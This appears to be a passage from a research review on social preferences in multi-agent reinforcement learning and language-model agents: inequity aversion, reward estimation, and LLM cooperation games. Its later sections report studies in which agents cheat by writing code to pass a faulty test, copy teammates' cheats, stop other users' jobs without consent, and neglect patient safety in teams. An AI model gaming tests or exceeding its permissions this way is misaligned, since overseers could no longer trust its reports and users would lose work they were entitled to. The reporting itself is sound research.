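The model predicts the directions of the four effects correctly, but not their sizes. Correct directions alone are weak evidence, as Meehl (1967) explains in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*. Almost any two groups of people differ at least slightly on almost any measure, so an experiment precise enough to detect small differences will nearly always find one. A worthless theory that predicts only the direction will then be right about half the time. It would get all four directions right with a probability of 1/16 if they were independent, but they are not, since more cleaning makes more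 apples grow. Earlier research had also already given good reason to expect people to contribute more when others could identify them.

Even a much closer match would not show that people and agents cooperate for the same reason. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, call it a logical fallacy to infer a shared mechanism from similar behavior, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. The participants may have cleaned more because they cared about their reputation, and their answers about worrying what others thought support this. But the bars also showed them who was free riding, which made it easier to fine the right person and riskier to stay in the orchard. Conditional cooperators could also use the bars to match what others did. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed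 all of these factors at once.

### What turn taking adds

The prediction about turn taking is more informative, because the reward has no term for it. Five agents could also contribute equally by each cleaning a separate stretch of the river. Agents in earlier studies had solved Clean Up in various ways, so the prediction could have been wrong.

To score turn taking, McKee and colleagues listed the players in the order in which they entered the river to clean. Each entry scores 0 if the same player made the previous one, 0.25 if one other entry came in between, and so on up to 1 for four or more. The episode's score is the average across entries. Two players who alternate score about 0.25, while five who rotate in a fixed order score 1.

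If every entry were by a player picked at random, the average would be about 0.59:

0.16 × 0.25 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.1024 × 0.75 + 0.4096 × 1 = 0.59

The identifiable agents scored 0.75, clearly above what random order would produce. The human groups scored close to that level, with 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable. Identifiability changed people's behavior, but they may only have shared the work more evenly, without rotating. Both papers call this a turn-taking strategy, which is a stronger claim than the scores support.

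The result for territoriality has a similar weakness. The score equals 1 divided by the average number of players who entered each visited square of the river. When players were identifiable, this average rose from about 2.4 to 2.8 for people and from about 1.7 to 2.4 for agents. Players who spend more time cleaning are likely to cross paths more often, so the extra cleaning alone would produce some of this overlap.

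Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn taking accounted for 47% of the effect of identifiability on collective return among the agents and 29% among the people. But the researchers did not vary turn taking separately, so groups that were more cooperative in general may have taken turns more and earned more without one causing the other.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn taking emerged because it is easier to learn than dividing up the river. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner come back can learn that the apples will soon run out unless someone else goes to clean. Dividing the river requires all five players to stay in their own areas long enough to find out that it works, and agents that start by moving randomly will almost never do that. People don't start by moving randomly, but video games may have taught them to explore the whole map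 rather than stay in one area.

If so, turn taking may depend more on the game than on the players' motives. The game can't fully explain the agents' turn taking, because the anonymous agents played the same game and took turns much less. But the identifiable agents also had better information about when others had stopped cleaning, which would help them time their turns whatever their motive. Giving selfish agents the same contribution records, without the reputation reward, would show how much of the turn taking comes from the information alone.

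## Judging other agents' welfare without seeing their rewards, 2022 to 2026

Agents that care about reputation need to know how much the others have cleaned, which an onlooker could see. Agents with inequity aversion, a social value orientation or altruism need to know how much reward the others have received, and in most experiments they read that number directly from the simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), Mohamed Mohamed, Harshil Kotamreddy and Marcos Jose object that people see what happens to others but not how rewarding it is for them, and that companies making competing self-driving cars have no reason to tell each other what their cars are designed to maximize. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. If agents cooperate only because they can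 read each other's rewards, their success in a simulation is weak evidence that they would cooperate outside it.

The influence reward avoids this problem because it depends only on what others do, but it does not measure how well they are doing.

### Knowing how others fare and caring about it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out how someone else is doing, from motivational empathy, which is caring about it and wanting to help. A fairness or altruism formula supplies only motivational empathy. Researchers have usually avoided the need for cognitive empathy by letting agents see each other's rewards.

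Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separately tested the effects of seeing a partner's energy and having a stake in it. One agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other source. At every step, each agent's energy had a 10% chance of dropping from high to low, and it stayed low until the agent ate. When the agent with the food could see its partner's energy but had no stake in it, it rarely shared. When the partner's need counted half as much as its own, it shared often, and both agents survived much longer. An agent that had such a stake and could also see the partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it.

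An agent can also estimate how another is doing by imagining itself in the other's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) simulated a robot and a cat sharing a room in which either could injure the other. The robot had learned how good each situation was for itself, and it judged the cat's situation by swapping their positions and applying the same values. The more weight the robot gave to this estimate, the less often it injured the cat. It also survived less time, partly because an injured cat left the room and was no longer a danger. *EMOTE* (2023) likewise models another agent's values on the learner's own, which assumes the two are alike in relevant ways.

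Kong and colleagues instead use perspective-taking to predict what another agent will do. Their agent imagines what the other sees, predicts its move, and then works out whether the move it made left their agent better off than expected. Their agent gives more of its own reward to agents whose moves helped it. This is closer to returning favors than to empathy, since the agent never estimates how well the others are doing.

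### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Yu Wei and colleagues tried to improve the caring part in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they wrote for a 2022 conference and posted in July 2026. With two agents, the utility is:

utility = [α × ownᵖ + (1 − α) × other'sᵖ]^(1/p)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and p sets how much the agent dislikes inequality. When p is 1, the formula is a plain weighted average, as in the prosocial agents of Peysakhovich and Lerer. As p falls, the smaller of the two returns matters more. In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues used an α of 0.3 and a p of 0.2. The table applies this α to different ways of dividing 20 apples.

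| Own apples | Other's apples | Utility if p = 1 | Utility if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 5 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

An agent that uses the plain average would prefer to give everything away, which is why some agents in groups of strong altruists cleaned and never ate. With a p of 0.2, an agent is still generous but prefers to keep something for itself.

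Unlike inequity-averse agents, these agents also compare what each agent earns from now until the end of the episode. An agent that is cleaning therefore gets credit for the apples it eats later.

In a version of Clean Up where the cleaning tool failed half the time, both of the new agents in a pair cleaned regularly in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. The new agents also earned more than twice as much reward per step (0.31 versus 0.14). When Wei and colleagues varied the weights, stronger altruism led to more cleaning, while a stronger dislike of inequality mainly spread the cleaning more evenly. In Harvest, the new agents again earned more (0.72 versus 0.43), but each method seems to have had only one training run.

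These comparisons used only two agents, and the new agents rarely punished free riders. The new agents still need access to the other agents' exact rewards.

### Using one's own rewards as a guide

Mohamed and colleagues remove that need. During training, each of their agents receives the others' observations and actions but no rewards except its own. It then does the following:

1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. In Clean Up, for example, it learns that eating an apple is worth 1 point.
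2. It applies this model to another agent's observations and actions, which tells it what it would have earned in the other's place.
3. It adds up these estimates for each agent, with older ones gradually fading, just as the 2018 inequity-averse agents did with true rewards.
4. It puts the totals into an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion or altruism.

An agent that only cleans might forget the reward for eating an apple, so each agent keeps training on stored examples of its own past rewards.

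The social preference can be added to the agent's reward, which is simpler, or the reward can stay the same and the policy update can change. The policy update is the training step that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The changed version also takes into account whether the outcome was better than expected for the other agents, judged by the agent's own reward model and expectations.

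A total of past rewards makes an agent that is cleaning look badly off, even if it will soon have plenty to eat. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead. Each agent already has a critic, a part of its network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and it can apply this critic to what another agent sees:

assessment = faded total + w × γ × critic's estimate of the other's future

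The factor w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) puts the two parts on the same scale. If γ is 0.99 and totals fade by 5% per step, w is 0.2. Suppose an agent that has been eating has a total of 10 and one that has been cleaning has a total of 2, a gap of 8. If the critic predicts 30 more points for the eater and 60 for the cleaner, the assessments are about 15.9 and 13.9, and the gap shrinks to about 2. If it predicts the same number for both, the gap stays at 8, so the look-ahead narrows the gap only when the critic predicts more points for the cleaner than for the eater.

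### Who ate and who cleaned

Mohamed and colleagues tuned each type of agent on three random seeds and then trained it again on eight new ones. The table shows the results for groups of five in Clean Up. Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it is higher when the total is larger or more evenly divided. Two agents with 50 apples each have a Nash welfare of 50, while a pair with 100 and 0 has a Nash welfare of about 9.

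| Motive and source of information | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Altruism, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Altruism, own estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Altruism, own estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, own estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

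The altruists with true rewards gathered the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. The inequity-averse agents that relied on their own estimates gathered about 12% fewer apples and shared them almost equally. Their two poorest members did 51% of the cleaning, not far from the 40% they would have done under an equal split. The difference in total apples could be due to chance, since the altruists' results varied a lot between runs, but the difference in Nash welfare is too large to be due to chance.

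These results do not show that hiding rewards makes agents fair. The comparison of 270 with 70 also compares inequity aversion with altruism. For inequity aversion alone, the gap is 270 to 178, and much of that may come from the look-ahead, which doubled the total for agents using their own estimates. Altruists whose reward included their own estimates divided the apples almost as unequally as those that saw the true rewards.

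An equal motive doesn't make agents share a job that only some can do at a time. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before those at the door can leave and earn 10 points each. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Several types of agent reached this total without seeing others' rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

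Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and reduced the value of further gains for agents that had been ahead. Inequity-averse agents with this record shared the lever in all eight runs, but the total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, and each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three pulled it only 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18% of the time.

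### Inequity-averse agents in the retest

The experiments also retested agents built like those of Hughes and colleagues, which compare true past rewards. The table shows their collective return.

| Game | Selfish | Inequity aversion, true rewards | Inequity aversion, own estimates and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 5 agents | −0.3 | 17 | 17 |
| Clean Up, 3 agents | 373 | 820 | 664 |
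| Clean Up, 5 agents | 248 | 964 | 1,353 |
| Clean Up, 7 agents | 313 | 345 | 1,006 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | −1,935 | 271 |

The original design still clearly helped in Escape Room and in smaller Clean Up groups, whereas it helped in neither game in the 2023 comparison by Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi. With seven agents in Clean Up, the design made almost no difference. Mohamed and colleagues think true past rewards exaggerate the gap between eaters and cleaners. Agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating, so tuning settled on a weak dislike. They say they haven't tested this explanation directly.

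In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, only the beam that fines other agents can produce such a large negative total. The results varied so widely that a few disastrous runs probably account for most of that total. In 2018, a dislike of being behind had helped in Harvest because agents fined those that took too much. The retest used more agents, a different learning algorithm and a view of the whole map, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that fines can easily become excessive.

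### Harder games and narrower views

Commons Harvest was also the hardest game for agents that relied on their own estimates. The best of these agents, altruists that used the estimates in the policy update, earned 416, compared with 657 for altruists that saw true rewards. Their reward model used image features that were not trained to recognize rewards, and the 50-point fine dominated what it learned.

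The agents with true rewards, however, divided their points unequally. One of them took about 560 of the 657 points, and the group's Nash welfare was 6, compared with 36 for the agents using estimates. But agents that ignored everyone else and only had their own reward rescaled reached 42, so a high Nash welfare in this game is not evidence of a social motive.

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. When agents saw only the 15 by 15 squares around them, as in the 2018 study, inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up, even though their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Removing the look-ahead raised their earnings to 111, and raised those of agents that saw true rewards from nothing to 573. The critic apparently misjudged other agents' prospects from unfamiliar parts of the map, so the agents reacted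 to inequality that did not exist. Altruists with the estimates in the policy update still gathered about 1,280 apples.

The method also replaces access to other agents' rewards with access, during training, to exactly what those agents observe. People have neither kind of access to one another. Yoshida and Man's approach is closer to what people do. In part of their study, each agent showed an outward "expression" that depended on its energy. An agent learned to read its own expressions and then applied what it had learned to its partner's.

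### When agents value things differently

Judging others by one's own rewards should work best when everyone values the same things equally. Mohamed and colleagues tested a case where they don't, making apples worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards still left the poorest agent better off than those that saw the true rewards (224 versus 117).

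This is weaker support than it seems, because no type of agent took into account that some agents valued apples more than others did. Those agents ate about as many apples as the rest, even when everyone could see the true rewards. The test therefore can't show whether an agent that would otherwise respect others' tastes would wrongly assume they match its own, as people often do.

Seeing each other's true rewards can mislead agents that value the same things differently. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) made apples in Harvest worth 0.5 points to half of the agents and 1.5 to the rest. Inequity-averse agents with the low rewards fell behind whatever they did and eventually stopped moving. Agents whose social value orientation aimed for equal rewards attacked those with high rewards, which narrowed the gap without making anyone more cooperative.

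Demir and colleagues instead compare each agent's total with its own lowest and highest totals so far. An agent at 4 on a range from 0 to 5 counts as equal to one at 12 on a range from 0 to 15, since both are at 80%. Agents also share this information only with others they can see, and those agents may pass on older information about the rest. Together, the two changes led to more cooperation. The agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at every step, but they still have to report their own success honestly.

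### Fitting guilt to people

Researchers chose the social weights of all these agents by hand or by searching for the best result. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to take the weight from human data instead. They used a public data set of 40 people from *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. When the partner did badly in a lottery, participants' happiness fell more if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had. Gädeke and colleagues treat this extra drop as guilt.

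Mehta and Shah estimated the extra drop at 1.118 and used this number as the weight w in an agent's reward:

reward = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, and it counts only if the agent chose the lottery. The table shows how often agents chose the safe option for two.

| Weight on guilt | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
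| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 (set by hand) | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 45.9% |
| People | 48.4% |

The fitted weight, 1.118, came closest to human behavior, and Mehta and Shah had estimated it from happiness ratings, not from the choices they then compared. But its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16, and the estimate is not significantly different from 1, or even from 0 (p = 0.44). Each weight was also tested in only one training run, so the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% may be due to chance.

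The units don't match either. The 1.118 is in points on a 100-point happiness scale per bad outcome, while the formula requires a weight per unit of money the partner loses. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 1, the same method would have given a weight of about 0.011, making the agent almost selfish.

The human choices may not reflect guilt. In one experiment, Gädeke and colleagues found that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for themselves and a partner than for themselves alone. In the other, they found no difference. Much of people's caution was therefore probably ordinary dislike of risk, which the agents lack. An agent choosing only for itself has no partner to feel guilty about, so it would presumably pick the safe option about 10% of the time, far less often than people do.

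Fitting a motive's weight to people's behavior could still be better than setting it by hand if the aim is to model or predict human behavior. The estimate would have to be precise, use the same units as the agent's reward, and predict choices in new situations, such as when the partner is absent. A designer who only wants agents to cooperate has no special reason to use a weight estimated from people, and the best weight may be quite different.

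## Social motives in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Since about 2023, researchers have given language models the same games that economists and psychologists use with people, to find out how the models behave before anyone adds a social motive. An agent in Clean Up starts with random moves, and its designer knows which social motive the reward contains because the designer wrote it. A language model is first trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. It may therefore already share money in a dictator game or return favors in a prisoner's dilemma when someone first uses it as an agent.

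### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model that contributes little to a common project may care only about its own payoff, or it may have reasoned badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both possibilities together. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a game about contributing enough to avert a likely loss, and a game about harvesting a shared resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the model knew. Up to a constant factor, the assumed utility is:

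utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × |gap between the payoffs| + e × environmental outcome

Here *a* is altruism, which runs from 0 to 1, and *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment. An *a* of 0.5 corresponds to a social value orientation of 45°.

The second half of the method describes how utility turns into a choice. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value of the action), so a model chooses at random when β is 0 and nearly always picks the highest-value action when β is high. Other parameters account for shortsightedness, repeating the last move and random slips, so that an occasional blunder isn't mistaken for a preference.

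The same models also took 15 one-shot tests, including tasks of the kind used in the slider measure. When the prompt didn't tell them what to value, all three had an altruism of about 0.5 in the tests and close to 0 in every game. To see how much this matters, suppose each token in a common project returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. If only the payoffs count, contributing is worthwhile when

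0.8a > 0.6(1 − a), so a > 0.43

An agent with the level of altruism measured in the tests would contribute everything, but one with the level shown in the games would contribute nothing. The mismatch persisted in the last round of the games, so failing to plan ahead can't fully explain it.

Estimates from one game predicted choices in the other games better than the tests did. The models also responded when the prompt assigned priorities, such as caring only about the partner. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. But Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each instruction, so different wording might change the estimates.

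### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated and competed, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions. The table shows three models in repeated games, most of which had ten rounds.

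| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played almost like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then always defected, as would a player who wanted a good reputation only for its benefits. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have applied the argument that nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

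Cooperation also changed between model generations. It rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. The fall seems limited to OpenAI's small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that upgrades to a newer version of a model may therefore get an agent that treats its partners quite differently.

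The comparison between large and small models is less reliable. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the smaller ones also played each other. A model that copies its partner will cooperate more if its partner does, so part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's large and small models may be due to their different partners. Different partners can't explain why GPT-5 Nano defected even after its partner had cooperated. Affonso had planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal, but did not do so on a large scale.

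### Changing generosity from the inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the internal source of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In a dictator game with 100 units to divide, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with 28% for people in Engel's meta-analysis. Giving rose to 49.1% when the prompt described the model as generous and fell to 22.1% when described as selfish.

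The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break up a model's internal activity into separate signals called features. They selected the 2,048 features, out of more than eight million, that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish one. Doing this to 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 chosen at random from the other selected features.

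Zhang and colleagues next combined the differences into a single adjustment that works without either description in the prompt. In a trust game, pushing the model toward generosity raised the amount it sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 2.8%. The model's behavior in ultimatum and public goods games also shifted as expected. Its answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment doesn't just produce larger numbers.

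This is good evidence that the same features affect giving in several games, but weaker evidence that the model has a lasting concern for others. The researchers found the features by changing a word in the instructions, so the features may represent how the prompt tells the model to act. The model's ordinary behavior also doesn't fit altruism well. It gave away nearly half of the money in the dictator game but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where the amount sent increases before the other player receives it. The model may have learned that an even split is the usual answer to a dictator game.

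### Reputation and gossip

Repeated play and reputation both give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models respond to each. Six models played four social dilemmas and were told to maximize their own points. On the scale below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
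| One-shot game | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with the records of the partner's past partners as well | 0.23 |
| A mediator who can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts about payments between players | 0.80 |

The newer models almost always defected in the one-shot games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of them, though it cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. The two sets of games differed in both their instructions and their number of rounds, so it's unclear which difference mattered more, but whether the model cooperates clearly depends on the situation.

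In theory, a record of past behavior can sustain cooperation here as well as repeated play can. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, and agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. But the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Knowing whom a partner had dealt with should help an agent recognize a justified refusal to cooperate, but scores were slightly lower when agents had this information. Milinski and colleagues found that people also tend to ignore it. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because the game is simple or because it appears so often in training text.

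Open-ended gossip seems to work better than a bare record. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had agents play a donation game in which no pair met twice. After each decision, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones that express different degrees of approval. Donors become recipients in the next round, so a donor who pays a cost *c* now can expect a benefit *b* one round later. If the agent discounts that benefit by a factor γ, helping pays when

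γb ≥ c, so γ ≥ c/b

This is the ratio from Nowak and Sigmund's model, with the agent's patience in place of the chance that others know its record. The result assumes that the game has no known end and that agents trust the gossip. If nobody acts on it, defecting remains the best reply.

Gossip improved cooperation across the eight models tested, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages. Without gossip, a selfish agent has no reason to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped in that condition, but GPT-4o Mini did 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues regard such helping as a failure to follow the incentives, though a psychologist might call the same behaviour altruism in a person. They also found that models trained for reasoning were better at limiting cooperation to situations where it benefited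 them.

### Favoring one's own group

Agents that know nothing else about a stranger may treat the stranger according to its group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them play ten rounds of dividing points between a member of each group. Each agent then decided how to allocate ten more points. The table shows the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group. The third column instead shows how much playing the ten rounds added to this difference.

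| Model | Label only, nothing to keep | Label only, can keep points | Added by ten rounds, can keep points | After seeing its group favor itself | After seeing its group favor the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

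Earlier studies had reported strong favoritism based on a label alone, but their agents had to give all the points away. When agents could keep points, the label mattered much less and past behavior mattered more. For the last two columns, Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented ones. Most models copied their group's behavior in those rounds, even when it favored the other group. GPT-6 Astra had seemed impartial only because it opened every game with an even split, so its history contained only even splits. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favoritism toward its own.

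An individual's record could outweigh their group's record. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. The prompt's wording mattered most for weaker models. Rewriting it in plain prose reduced the effect of the ten rounds on GPT-4.1 Mini from 3.8 points to about zero, but nine stronger models showed a clear effect with every wording tested.

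### Conformity and the spread of cheating

Several researchers have repeated Asch's conformity experiment with language models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) shows a model seven identical wrong answers before it replies, then measures how the result changes when the model has an ally or when a label identifies the other participants. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) confirmed that leading models conform. They asked the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus, because language models answer partly at random and a single changed answer proves little. They could then measure the strength of the influence by how far the whole distribution of answers shifted.

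*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy each other's cheating. The agents wrote programs, and one of the tests used to check them was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

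A single accepted cheat also raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

A teammate's accepted cheat may suggest that cheating is allowed, or it may just show how to do it. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative and informational influence, and Vaid found evidence for both:

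- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, though the code was the same.
- Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway.

The second result involved no teammates, so some apparent peer influence may be a response to any sign of what the system will accept.

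After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). The effect depended on what was in the conversation and the model's weights never changed, so the cheating had apparently not become a lasting trait.

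Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw six neighbors' code, none of it marked as accepted. After one cheater was planted, the share of cheaters reached 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

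### Leaving it to somebody else

People are often slower to help when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of Claude models. One manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible.

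Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs a single agent built. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the teams did only 3 points worse. A safety test of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviors reduced the average gap between the two from 24 points to 4. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but the AI model that labeled the behaviors had access to each program's results, which could have biased the labels. The same behaviors explained less of the gap in the news task.

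Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. The agents may have neglected the patients because they followed their instructions closely, rather than because they cared less.

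*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

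The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, whereas Opus 5 never did. This interference usually coincided with higher total value, so the more considerate agents were not always better for the group.

Clearer instructions often solved the problem. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Telling them to book a visit the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent without these instructions reached 84.3%. The agents had failed mostly because they offered alternatives or later dates, which doesn't require a selfish motive.

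### Training with moral rewards

Designers can also add a social motive to a language model on purpose, by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues had a small model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and rewarded it with

reward = game payoff + α × moral term

One moral term penalizes the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round. Another rewards the total payoff of both players. With the payoffs from the first section, defecting earns 2 extra points if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects. A penalty above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice in any single round against someone who has just cooperated. The penalty does not apply against someone who has just defected, so it supports conditional cooperation, which a fixed social value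 orientation cannot do.

The trained model also applied what it had learned to other games of the same kind. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. An agent that has learned to choose between two options in a payoff table may not treat people fairly when it negotiates a contract.

Other researchers have changed what the reward measures. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a method that replaces the moral term for actions with a score from 0 to 4 for the model's written reasoning, added to the game payoff. Another AI model does the scoring, and the researchers had not checked its scores against human judgments. A model trained this way might learn to write whatever scores well, so the score includes a penalty for gaming it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents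 with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated what a selfish player and a moral player would each do in a prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices rather than learn by trial and error.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can also teach agents to influence others. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), agents trained on games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, became good at guessing other players' roles. They learned to sway votes when the reward explicitly counted that effect. Unlike the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, this one specifies which change in others' behavior earns reward.

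*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites evidence that moral constraints encourage language models to cooperate but can make them easier for selfish agents to exploit, which is an old weakness of altruistic agents.

### Preferences or patterns of text

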